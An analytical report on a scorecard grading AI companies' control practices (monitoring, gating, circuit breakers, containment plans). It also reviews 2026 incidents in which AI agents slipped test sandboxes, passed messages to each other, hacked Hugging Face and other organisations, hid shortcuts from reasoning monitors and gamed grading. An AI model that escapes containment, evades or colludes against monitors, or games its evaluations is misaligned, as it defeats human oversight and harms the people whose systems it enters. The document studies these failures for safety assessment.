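| Logging | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Third-party review | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Monitor efficacy, gated actions and circuit-breaking, taken together | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| Containment plan | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Excluding Anthropic, the companies as a group scored exactly as well for containment plans as for logging. OpenAI scored 3 for containment and Google scored 2. Neither scored higher on any other practice, so their logging scores must be the same or lower.

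The reading therefore fits Anthropic very well, which scored 3 for logging and 0 for containment, but it doesn't describe the industry. Among the other four companies, the weakest results are in monitor efficacy, gated actions and circuit-breaking. The difference is small, at 1.25 against 1.5, so I wouldn't conclude much from it. It would make sense, though, because a company can write a containment plan in a few weeks, while publishing a catch rate requires a working monitor and a team that has tried to fool it.

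Outside evidence also suggests that the companies' plans for stopping a model are thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies' written safety policies in 2025, called their measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped". The policies typically described open research directions instead of safeguards. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds used words like "severe" without measurable conditions. This matters especially for containment, because if the plan is to shut a model down when the danger is "severe", managers will still have to argue about whether it is severe while the model is running.

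However, the same assessment casts some doubt on the idea that companies are good at seeing what their systems do. Most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. A company might log everything its agents do and still look only for the kinds of misbehaviour it has already thought of.

### Changing the weights

Guidelight counts the six practices equally, which is simple but not obviously right.

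A reader could reasonably give the containment plan more weight, because it is the only safeguard left if the monitoring misses a problem for weeks and the gates let it through. Equal weights also arguably give too much credit for monitoring. Logging, monitor efficacy and circuit-breaking all depend on the same monitoring system, so a company with a good one has an advantage on half the scorecard.

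A plan for a future emergency could be given less weight because it is mostly a document, and managers under commercial pressure might not follow it. Logging and gating are in use every day, and a test result for a monitor is better evidence than a promise about what would happen in an emergency.

The table below shows the averages under both views. The equal-weight column is Guidelight's own, and the others are new calculations from its scores.

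| Company | Equal weights | Containment plan left out | Containment plan counted twice | Containment plan counted four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.14 | 1.67 |
| OpenAI | 2.50 | 2.40 | 2.57 | 2.67 |
| Google | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.57 | 1.67 |
| xAI | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Meta | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.44 |

Counting the containment plan twice means adding its score to the total again and dividing by seven instead of six. OpenAI's total rises from 15 to 18, for an average of 2.57. Anthropic scored zero on the plan, so its total stays at 15 and its average is 2.14. That lowers Anthropic's grade from a C+ to a C. Leaving the plan out would raise it to a B.

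OpenAI and Anthropic tie for first place only if all the practices are weighted equally. OpenAI scores one point lower than Anthropic on each of three practices and three points higher on containment. Giving containment even slightly more weight than each of the other practices would put OpenAI ahead, and giving it slightly less would put Anthropic ahead. Naming either company the best of the five therefore depends on a choice of weights about which reasonable people could disagree.

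OpenAI's lead over Google, xAI and Meta depends much less on the weights. OpenAI's lowest score is a 2, and none of the other three scores higher than 2 on any practice. No weighting of the six practices would put any of them ahead of OpenAI, and one could tie with it only if the weighting counted nothing except practices on which both have a 2.

Anthropic scores higher than Google under most weights, but not all. If the other five practices are weighted equally, containment would have to count four times as much as each of them for Google to catch up with Anthropic, as the last column shows. For xAI to catch up, it would have to count eleven times as much. However the other practices are weighted, Google can't come out ahead if containment makes up less than a third of the total. I think a third is a lot for a single practice, but someone whose main fear is a model that resists shutdown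 might disagree.

Google stays third if any one practice is counted twice or dropped. It leads xAI by four points and Meta by five, and no single practice can give either of them more than two points.

xAI ranks fourth, ahead of Meta, only because of its 1 point for containment. Both companies have four points from the other five practices, so they would tie if containment were left out. If Meta scored higher than xAI on any of those five, giving that practice enough weight would put Meta ahead.

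Whatever the weights, an average lets a high score on one practice make up for a low score on another. Suppose a company notices 90% of serious incidents but can stop only 10% of those it notices. It stops 9% of all serious incidents, although the two figures average 50%.

Ranking each company by its weakest practice would avoid this problem. OpenAI would then be clearly first with a 2. Google would have a 0 or a 1, and Anthropic, xAI and Meta would all have a 0. This seems too harsh, because it treats Anthropic, which has one gap, the same as Meta, which has several. Still, a company in Anthropic's position would get little help from its average if it ever needed the one practice it hasn't shown it has.

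### Errors in the scores

A one-point change in a single score moves a company's average by about 0.17, which is the difference between xAI's average and Meta's. A one-point increase would also raise Meta's grade from an F to a D-, because its average is 0.67 and a D- requires 0.7.

If each score has a one-in-four chance of being a point too high and the same chance of being a point too low, and the errors are independent, there is about a 27% chance that Meta should rank ahead of xAI and a further 15% chance that they should tie. The chance that xAI should at least tie with Google is about 8%, and the chance that Google should at least tie with OpenAI is about 1%. These estimates are rough, since a score of 0 can't be too high.

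Random scoring errors could easily explain the order of the bottom two companies, but they almost certainly don't explain Google's distance from the top two. Errors in the same direction would be more serious. For example, if the scorers consistently missed documents from companies that publish their safety work in obscure places, those companies would look worse on every practice.

### How other graders ranked them

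The Future of Life Institute's broader July 2026 index put the same three companies at the top. Anthropic led five of its six domains, helped by relatively strong transparency and technical research. OpenAI led the sixth, risk assessment, because it ran a wider range of evaluations and worked with various outside testers.

The graders disagree about xAI and Meta. In the July index, Axios reported, Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A month later, Guidelight put xAI one point ahead of Meta. Both results could be right, since a company might do better on control than on the rest of its safety work. But the lead is so small that I'd treat the two as tied.

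There is little sign that the Guidelight founders' quarrels with xAI and OpenAI affected these scores. xAI did no worse than the July index suggested it would, and OpenAI tied for first place.

Google got the same C as OpenAI in the July index, but scored six points lower than OpenAI on Guidelight's scorecard. Although the letters aren't strictly comparable, Google looks much further behind OpenAI on control than on safety as a whole, at least judging by the control work it has made public.

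## What did the study find at OpenAI and Anthropic, and how did they respond?

The three practices on which Anthropic beat OpenAI were gated actions, circuit-breaking and third-party review.

| Practice | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | 3 | 3 |
| Monitor efficacy | 3 | 3 |
| Gated actions | 2 | 3 |
| Circuit-breaking | 2 | 3 |
| Third-party review | 2 | 3 |
| Containment plan | 3 | 0 |

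Summaries of the scorecard give Guidelight's reasons only for the two containment scores. The likely reasons for the other scores have to be inferred from what the companies had and hadn't published.

We found no reply from OpenAI or Anthropic to Guidelight, Reuters or TechCrunch. They may have replied, since summaries of news stories often leave out company comments. Guidelight also let the companies correct errors, so they may have raised any complaints privately.

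### How OpenAI watches its agents

OpenAI's score of 3 for logging probably rests on its March post about monitoring its coding agents, which gave the share of traffic that the monitor missed and how soon it read each session. This was quick progress, since the Future of Life Institute had found no public control plan at OpenAI in July 2025.

The post covers only coding agents, though. The models that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI took several days to notice that they had escaped. A company can monitor nearly all its coding traffic and still see very little of what happens in a test where it has deliberately weakened a model's safeguards. To score a 4, OpenAI would probably have to publish coverage figures for all its internal uses, including tests.

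The 3 for monitor efficacy is harder to explain, because the March figures measure coverage and speed, not how much the monitor misses. Guidelight presumably found other evidence that the monitor works. A full set of test results for each kind of agent is probably missing.

### What kept OpenAI at 2 on three practices

The March monitor works too late to count as a gate. OpenAI did add restrictions in August, when it paused some work on its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI tightened access and monitoring at the same time, according to SoftwareReviews' *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). The blogger Goryachev writes that OpenAI moved Astra into isolated testing environments.

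Isolation and tighter access limit what an agent can reach. Gating requires approval for certain actions, and is meant for an agent that needs access to something dangerous to do its job, such as a database it must update but not delete. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a list of the actions its agents need approval for, or how often approval is denied. In PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Kok Tin Gan, who runs the cybersecurity firm NyxLab, said to expect more incidents and that preventing them increasingly depends on what authority agents have and "which actions require approval."

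The Astra pause is again only partial evidence of circuit-breaking. It showed that OpenAI's managers can stop work on a model after studying its test results, but a circuit breaker has to work even when no manager is available. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said that it has a circuit breaker or published a threshold for triggering one. SoftwareReviews also listed "unclear stop rules" among the causes of trouble in two outside tests of OpenAI's models. OpenAI may not deserve all the blame, because the outside testers presumably wrote some of the rules.

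Tests like these may also explain the score of 2 for third-party review. Outsiders who test a model learn how it behaves, but they need access to OpenAI's own monitor and its records to learn whether the monitor would have caught that behavior.

According to SoftwareReviews, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to publish some of those records, the step-by-step traces of what the agents did in the attack. He also called for a general duty to disclose agents' instructions and actions after cyber incidents. Until OpenAI publishes the traces, outsiders have to rely heavily on its own account.

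### OpenAI's 3 for containment

Guidelight reportedly attributed OpenAI's containment score to the company's record of pausing workloads after incidents. That record is in one respect better evidence than a promise, because OpenAI paused work even though doing so costs money and delays products. Goryachev points out that no American law required the company to pause work on Astra.

The Astra pause was a response to the model's capabilities; nobody had accused it of resisting its overseers. OpenAI had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Goryachev explains that a critical model can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems. The finding was preliminary, but OpenAI chose to act as if it were true. SoftwareReviews notes that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack.

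A model that is actively working against the company may have tampered with the evidence against it, and staff may disagree about whether the evidence shows bad intent or a bug. OpenAI's pauses don't show how it would handle such a case, which is probably why the score was no higher than 3.

On 18 August, the last day Guidelight accepted evidence, OpenAI published another statement, this one about paused training and new monitoring. It is unclear whether Guidelight counted it, since the scorers would have had to add it very late. The reason given for the containment score weakly suggests that they did. Guidelight gave credit for pauses after incidents, but the Astra pause on 7 August followed a capability test, so Guidelight may have meant a different pause, such as the one in the later statement. It may also have been using "incidents" loosely.

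Whether Guidelight counted the statement could decide which company came first. If Guidelight ignored it and it was worth another point, OpenAI would have 16 points with it, for an average of 2.67, and would rank ahead of Anthropic. If Guidelight counted it and it earned OpenAI a point, OpenAI would have 14 points without it, for an average of 2.33, and would rank behind Anthropic. OpenAI's grade would be a C+ in both cases.

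### Why Anthropic got a 0

Anthropic got a zero even though it publishes a lot about the risks of its models. Four days before the study's cutoff, it released its second Risk Report, a 186-page document on how its models could cause catastrophic harm and why it thinks they probably won't.

Guidelight reportedly gave the 0 because Anthropic described in that document how it responds to control incidents but did not name limiting a model's deployment as a possible outcome.

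If Anthropic caught a model trying to switch off the software that monitors it, staff would investigate, fix the vulnerability and perhaps retrain the model. Those steps are sensible, but they could take weeks, and thousands of copies of the model might keep working in the meantime. If the process doesn't list restricting the model as a possible outcome, it isn't a containment plan by Guidelight's definition, even if it is good at finding causes. That would explain why Anthropic got a 0 rather than a 1.

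Anthropic could almost certainly restrict one of its own models, but the score measures whether it has told the public when it would. Other companies may be in a similar position. One company told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it could roll a deployed model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. It had also run a live emergency drill in the past year and had a written plan with a trigger threshold, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. That sounds like most of a good containment plan, but the institute found no public version.

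The bigger problem with the 0 is that Guidelight may have judged the two companies differently. OpenAI got a 3 for pausing work after incidents, and Anthropic seems to have done that too. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic restarted outside cybersecurity tests with new controls after its models had broken into real organisations during such tests, so it must have stopped the tests first.

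The difference may be because Anthropic's pause affected outside testing, which is much narrower than its internal use of a model, or because the company may not have made the pause public by 18 August. Still, three points is a large difference. OpenAI might well have lost a point if Guidelight had scored both companies only on written plans, and Anthropic might have gained one if Guidelight had given both credit for past pauses. Either change would have put Anthropic alone in first place.

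### From "very low" to "low"

The Risk Report drew more attention for changing one of its ratings. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The rating is for catastrophic harm, so it can stay no higher than "low" even if a model breaks into several companies' systems.

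In February, Anthropic rated the alignment risk "very low". In April, it rated the risk from its model Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", and admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It considered these errors tolerable in that model, but called them evidence of "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models." In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card (a document describing a model's abilities and risks) for two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The summary had mistakenly given the alignment risk as "low" instead of "very low". Seven weeks later, Anthropic raised its rating to "low".

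The rating for known chemical and biological weapons rose along with the one for misalignment. According to the cybersecurity blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), these were the only two of the document's four kinds of threat to become more severe, and neither went above "low". Anthropic had discovered that one of its safeguards against misuse of its models hadn't been working for part of its traffic. The gap lasted eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A misuse filter falls outside Guidelight's control standard, which is about what AI systems do on their own, but eleven months is a long time for a company not to notice that a safeguard is off.

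### How Anthropic argued that the risk was low

Anthropic divided the misalignment risk into three parts: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in most situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. The risk from each part is

*p* × *h* × *u*

where *p* is the probability that the misalignment occurs, *h* is the harm it would cause if nobody stopped it, and *u* is the fraction of that harm that would get past the company's safeguards. The total risk is the sum of the three products. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure what goes into it.

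The case for small values of *p* and *h* rests mostly on how the models have behaved so far. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the argument about known misalignment. It says the models misbehave because they try too hard to complete the task they were given, and that Anthropic has seen no evidence of hidden misalignment. The company thinks pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about is very unlikely, because it would probably have shown up by now. Anthropic also thinks its models are bad at hiding their reasoning and actions. It is less confident about misalignment that appears only in certain circumstances, since tests may never create them.

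thezvi agrees with many of these conclusions but finds some of the evidence thin. The evidence that models can't hide much comes from tests, and a model that was good at hiding things might recognise a test. Anthropic accepts that if its models did have strong hidden abilities, many of its other claims would fail too.

The containment plan affects *u*, the share of a misaligned model's harm that Anthropic's staff would fail to prevent. If they would prevent 90% of the harm, *u* is 0.1. If they spent a week arguing about whether to restrict the model, and so prevented only half of the harm, *u* would be 0.5 and the same model would pose five times the risk. Anthropic claims that harm from known misalignment, and from misalignment that appears only in certain circumstances, is likely to be mitigated. Its "low" rating therefore depends partly on its ability to stop a misbehaving model, and Guidelight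 found no public plan for doing that.

This is also where thezvi is most sceptical. Two of the eight dangers Anthropic considers are a model copying itself to computers outside the company and a model that keeps running inside the company without permission. Anthropic argues that it would catch and deal with both. thezvi is unconvinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from escaping, and thinks an escape by its strongest current model would be quite bad. Anthropic is less confident about unknown, pervasive misalignment, and says the harm from it is only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. thezvi rejects even that, arguing that a company is unlikely to have mitigated something it hasn't detected.

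Taken together, Anthropic's claims would put the risk at "very low". Anthropic rated it "low" instead because it had become less certain of those claims, and thezvi agrees that this uncertainty alone justifies the higher rating.

### What the incidents say about Anthropic's 3s

The summer's break-ins fit that explanation. They did no catastrophic harm, but they showed that Anthropic could miss serious misbehaviour in its own tests. According to thezvi, a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times during these tests, including three in which it hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records.

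That is only about one hack for every 47,000 runs, but a monitor could have made the search manageable. If it had wrongly flagged one harmless run in a thousand, one person could have read the roughly 141 false alarms in a few days. So either no effective monitor was scanning these runs for break-ins, or the monitor missed them. Either possibility is a reason not to give Anthropic more than a 3 for monitor efficacy.

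Anthropic scored a 3 for logging. Among the problems the company disclosed, thezvi lists a case of unmonitored agents that had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. A company can't score near the top for logging if it left some of its most powerful agents unmonitored.

Third-party review is harder to assess. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can request an outside review of the Risk Report, but thezvi notes that it hadn't done so. The score of 3 probably reflects, in part, outside reviews of Anthropic's earlier work, such as those by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. An independent review of the Risk Report, with access to the underlying records, would be an obvious way to improve that score.

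The LessWrong post also mentions that when Anthropic published its Risk Report, it hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident involving Mythos 5 in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic therefore judged whether there was misalignment without having read one of the most relevant pieces of evidence.

Most of this is public only because Anthropic chose to disclose it. thezvi's opinion of the company improved somewhat, since thezvi had expected mistakes at least this bad but had not expected to hear about them all. Graders that rely on public evidence can end up marking a company down for admitting failures that another company would keep quiet. Guidelight reduces this problem by giving no credit when a company discloses nothing.

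### Why Anthropic didn't pause

Anthropic evidently didn't think the higher rating called for a pause. Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly, even as OpenAI held back Astra.

The Risk Report did disclose Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release. This wasn't a safety measure, since Anthropic told Axios that it regularly trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release and that Model 2 was one of them. The company was already using Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Keeping it from customers prevents them from misusing it but doesn't reduce the risk from using it internally.

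Model 2 also seems to be better at Anthropic's own work than the models the company sells. thezvi reports that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic was less sure than before how close its models were to automating research, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement. That uncertainty is a reason to want a containment plan for Model 2 in particular. By August Anthropic was relying on a more capable model, although it had warned in April that its standard of rigour wouldn't be good enough for such models.

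The case for continuing is that if the risk is low, a pause would set Anthropic back a lot and prevent little harm. Anthropic also assesses how much risk it adds given that other companies are building similar models. By that measure, a pause by one company achieves less because its rivals would continue. But every leading company can make this argument, including the ones with the worst safeguards.

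### Disclosures after the assessment

Some later announcements are relevant to the scores, though few would clearly raise them. Captain Compliance reports that Anthropic, in explaining its testing incidents, admitted relying too heavily on the test environment as a single layer of containment. Adding more layers should make a repeat less likely, but Guidelight doesn't score sandboxing separately, so Anthropic would get credit only if the new controls included something like an approval check or an automatic stop.

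The standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI discussed in September could help with third-party review. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) traced the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis proposed a body led by the United States and similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. It would test advanced models before companies deploy them. If "deploy" means release to the public, companies could already be using the models internally before the tests. A company's score for third-party review could improve only if the body also examined the company's monitors, gates and shutdown procedures.

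By December the companies were asking governments to intervene. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on AI on the same day. Guidelight gives no points for requesting regulation. Anthropic could improve on its score of 0 without a new law by publishing the conditions under which it would restrict one of its own models and naming who would decide.

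## What did the study find at Google, Meta and xAI, and how did they respond?

Google, Meta and xAI scored 18 points between them, only three more than Anthropic or OpenAI scored alone. Summaries of the scorecard leave out most of the three companies' individual scores but give averages for each practice. Removing Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores from these averages shows how the other three did as a group.

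| Practice | Average, Anthropic and OpenAI | Average, Google, Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Third-party review | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Monitor efficacy, gated actions and circuit-breaking, taken together | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Containment plan | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The three companies did best on third-party review, which depends heavily on other people's work. They did worst on monitor efficacy, gated actions and circuit-breaking, which require a company to build something and show that it works.

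Google, Meta and xAI scored a total of four points for third-party review, and none of them scored more than 2. xAI was the only one of the five companies that did not take part in a review by METR. If xAI scored 0 for that reason, Google and Meta must have scored 2 each.

None of the three companies appears to have replied publicly to the assessment. Since then, only Google seems to have published anything substantial about control.

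### Google's plan

Google got a 2 for its containment plan and a D+ overall, although Guidelight reportedly called its AI Control Roadmap the most specific forward-looking plan any company had published. Shah and Flynn (2026) announced the roadmap on 18 June in *Securing the future of AI agents*. It treats the AI agents inside Google as possible insider threats and has other AI systems supervise them. Monitoring and blocking become stricter as a model gets better at evading detection and causing harm.

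This was a big step from what Google had published a year earlier. Future of Life Institute's *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) lists an early sketch of a control plan at Google as of July 2025, but no safeguards in operation. Google wrote in its safety framework at the time that extra measures "may be warranted" once a model could reason in ways nobody could monitor, and called developing those measures "an area of active research."

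Even so, there are good reasons to give a plan less credit than a working safeguard. Shah and Flynn compare Google's approach to a driving instructor with dual controls, who trusts the student but can still brake. The student's parents would want to know that the second brake is already installed. If it is, anyone can test whether it works. Nobody can test a brake that is only planned, and installing it may reveal problems that the plan didn't show.

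Plans are also easy to change. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index complained that a "moving goalpost" had undermined companies' safety frameworks. The index also found that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, leaders' reassuring public messages didn't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. It concluded that stated commitments were an unreliable guide to actual safety. A company can also switch off a working monitor, but it has already paid for it, and its staff would probably notice.

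The roadmap also relies on Google to judge when a model is capable enough to need the next level of protection. If Google underestimates a model, it will keep using safeguards meant for a weaker one. This mistake is most likely with models that are good at evading detection, because they may also be good at hiding their abilities in tests.

Google could reply that building every safeguard now would be a waste. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), the company said in June that truly dangerous autonomous agents weren't here yet. About a month later, the public learned that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The attack suggests that a company may not have long to turn a plan into a working system, though it doesn't prove Google wrong about its own agents, because it involved another company's models running with reduced guardrails.

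The study marked Google down for having a roadmap instead of a containment plan. A containment plan has to be usable today, whereas Google's roadmap mostly describes what staff should build before a more dangerous model arrives. Shah and Flynn explain how a supervising AI can block a harmful action, but they don't say who would take the model itself out of service, or when.

That would explain why Google got a 2 while OpenAI got a 3 for actually pausing work. A 3 would not have changed Google's grade, because it would have brought Google's total to 10 points and a C- requires 11.

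### What Google already runs

Google's researchers have gone beyond planning and built an internal prototype that reviews what coding agents have done and passes suspicious cases to people. By June they had analysed a million coding tasks. They used what they learned to build a live monitor for another agent, Gemini Spark, so that Google can respond immediately to problems such as accidental data deletion.

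The figure of a million tasks doesn't show what share of the agents' work Google monitors. It would be about 91% if the agents had carried out 1.1 million tasks, but 1% if they had carried out 100 million. OpenAI's March post did give a share, which is probably why OpenAI has a 3 for logging while Google has a 2 at most.

Google evidently has figures like these. Shah and Flynn say that it constantly measures coverage (the fraction of traffic it monitors), recall (the catch rate) and response time, and that the roadmap lets it run drills to test its defences. But their announcement contains no results from the measurements or the drills. Publishing coverage and recall, and explaining how it tested its monitors, would be the most direct way for Google to raise its scores for logging and monitor efficacy.

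Google said that most of the events its monitoring flagged came from agents that misunderstood an instruction or were too eager to finish a task, rather than from adversarial intent. This is mildly reassuring, but flagged events are a biased sample. For example, if agents made 100 honest mistakes and committed 50 acts of sabotage, a monitor might catch 90% of the mistakes but only 20% of the sabotage, because the agents would try to hide the sabotage. It would then flag 90 mistakes and 10 acts of sabotage, so sabotage would make up a tenth of the flagged events despite being a third of the misbehaviour.

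The supervisors might also protect the models they are supposed to watch, and the flags would not reveal it. Axios quoted a warning that if a monitor does this, "the entire oversight architecture breaks." Tests with planted misbehaviour could reveal the problem, which is another reason to want the recall figure.

Shah and Flynn think it is enough to review an agent's work after a delay when the actions are low-risk and staff can reverse them. They write that Google "must shift to real-time prevention" for especially dangerous actions, such as major cyberattacks. The wording suggests that much of this was still to come in June, in which case a score of 1 or 2 for gated actions would make sense.

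Google also has safeguards that the six practices don't cover. Shah and Flynn mention sandboxing, and they say that Google gives agents more permissions as they earn trust through verified behaviour. Google's systems may therefore be better protected than its D+ suggests.

### Google's October documents

In October Google published two documents about the safety of its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

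This matters for control because Google's monitors read the models' written reasoning. If training teaches a model to leave its shortcuts out of that reasoning, an unchanged monitor will catch fewer of them. Dragan and Popa gave the mistake as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That policy protects the monitoring, and Google deserves credit for publishing the evidence behind it. But the evidence doesn't give a catch rate, so it probably wouldn't add much to the score for monitor efficacy.

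Dragan and Popa also reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. These results concern the model's behaviour, not Google's safeguards, so they wouldn't change a Guidelight score.

The longer document, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), has more than 25 pages on loss of control, mostly about how dangerous the model might be. Only about one page, under the heading "Monitoring and Prevention", covers AI control, or how Google would stop the model. The chapter on safeguards has no section on restricting or shutting down a model that resists its overseers.

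The report has a separate section on independent outside testing for each of three kinds of misuse: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Its assessment of loss of control has no such section. Even if it did, testing a model isn't the same as reviewing the company's controls.

Google also found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. It said AI was automating some parts of the work but people remained involved. That supports Google's view that it has time to carry out its roadmap, since people who work alongside agents have more chances to notice when something is wrong. However, a researcher who checks an agent's results may never look at how the agent got them.

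Google needs two more points for a C-, but the two documents might add at most one in Guidelight's next assessment, because one page on AI control leaves little room for the coverage figures, catch rates and approval rules that would earn higher scores.

### Meta

Meta scored only 4 points, none of them for its containment plan. If 2 of those points were for third-party review, it scored only 2 for logging, monitor efficacy, gated actions and circuit-breaking combined.

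Meta has published very little about how it monitors its own agents. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no control plan and no safeguards in operation at Meta. That December, Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025) reported that Meta and xAI had risk-management frameworks but lacked commitments to safety monitoring.

Since then Meta has become more willing to answer outsiders' questions. It didn't respond to the institute's questionnaire in 2025, but Axios reported that it was one of the five companies that completed the 2026 version. It also took part in METR's review, so most of what the public knows about Meta's monitoring probably comes from METR. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the public knows about Meta's August security incident only because the company chose to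 disclose it.

An outside review can be better evidence than a company's own account because the reviewer has less reason to flatter the company. But it describes only what the reviewer saw at the time. If Meta switched to a better or worse monitor the following month, nobody outside the company would know until the next review.

Meta has a written safety policy, as do the other four companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with one. The first version of Meta's policy, from February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it couldn't reduce.

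That commitment is serious, but it mainly concerns what people could do with a model, and the decision comes before release, when a containment plan isn't yet needed. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) shows the same gap in its ratings from July 2025. Meta scored 75% for having rules on whether to go ahead with a model, as high as any of the five companies, but only 10% for having procedures to escalate an incident.

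Meta has also written provisions on loss of control. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index counted them among the industry's constructive attempts, along with Google DeepMind's monitoring commitments, but its reviewers judged these attempts "entirely inadequate". No company got above a C- in that part of the index. Guidelight's score of 0 for Meta a month later suggests that the provisions didn't include a usable protocol for restricting a misbehaving model.

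Meta appears to have published nothing since August that fills that gap. Even a short protocol might give Meta the one point it needs for a D-.

### xAI

xAI received one of its 5 points for its containment plan. Guidelight's reason isn't known, but the point is most likely based on xAI's Risk Management Framework. In the February 2025 draft of that framework, xAI said it would temporarily shut down a system if keeping it running would make a catastrophe materially more likely.

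In its July 2025 ratings, the Future of Life Institute also gave xAI 75% each for its procedures for escalating an incident and for naming someone responsible for each key risk, and gave Google 0% for both. xAI was therefore ahead of Google at that point in deciding who would respond to an emergency. Google's roadmap came out almost a year after those ratings.

xAI's score of 1 seems fair. Its promise to shut down a dangerous system deserves some credit, since Anthropic got a 0 partly because it hadn't named restricting a model as a possible outcome. But xAI's managers would still have to decide during an emergency how likely a catastrophe must be before shutting a system down. The promise also doesn't cover cases where staff suspect that a model is resisting control but can't yet tell how much harm it might do.

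xAI has claimed to do most of what its framework describes. In Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), it is one of only two of the five companies, with Anthropic, whose survey answers said that most of their policies and safeguards were fully in operation. OpenAI was still putting its framework into practice, and the institute couldn't tell how far Google and Meta had got.

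Guidelight's low score is consistent with this, because a company can fully implement a policy that requires little. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index described xAI's and Meta's frameworks as limited in scope, measurability and independent oversight. If a framework doesn't require tests of the company's monitors, the company can follow it fully and still score 0 for monitor efficacy.

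It has also become harder for outsiders to check what xAI says. The company answered the institute's questionnaire in 2025 but, as Axios reported, not in 2026, and it stayed out of METR's review. xAI may also have few people whose job is to question its decisions. In the July 2025 ratings, it got 4% for advice and challenge, a category that includes having a senior risk officer with enough resources. That was the lowest score of the five companies, and Meta's was the next lowest at 21%.

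The other four points are harder to explain. If xAI got no points for third-party review, all four must come from logging, monitor efficacy, gated actions and circuit-breaking, and Meta would have only two points in those areas. It would be surprising if xAI had published twice as much evidence as Meta about its internal safeguards. Guidelight may instead have given xAI some credit for other outside testing, in which case Google or Meta scored below 2 for third-party review.

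xAI doesn't appear to have published anything since August that would raise its scores. If it does have a 0 for third-party review, joining METR's next review might be the easiest improvement. A 2 would bring its total to 7 points and its grade from a D- to a D.

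## What do the AI incidents of 2026 show about control in practice?

Guidelight graded what the companies had published about their safeguards. The incidents of 2026 show how some of those safeguards worked when a model misbehaved. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic already had monitoring that might have caught their agents, but neither had properly extended it to the kind of test where the break-ins happened.

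### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no known solution. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out the most the models could do. It intended the agents to work without internet access and without talking to each other.

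A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can now use, played a smaller part.

Agents had started getting around their restrictions two months earlier, during training. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files it couldn't reach, and spent a long time looking for a way past the barrier. Agents soon began leaving each other messages on an internal service that supplied them with software. By 26 May some had reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at the time.

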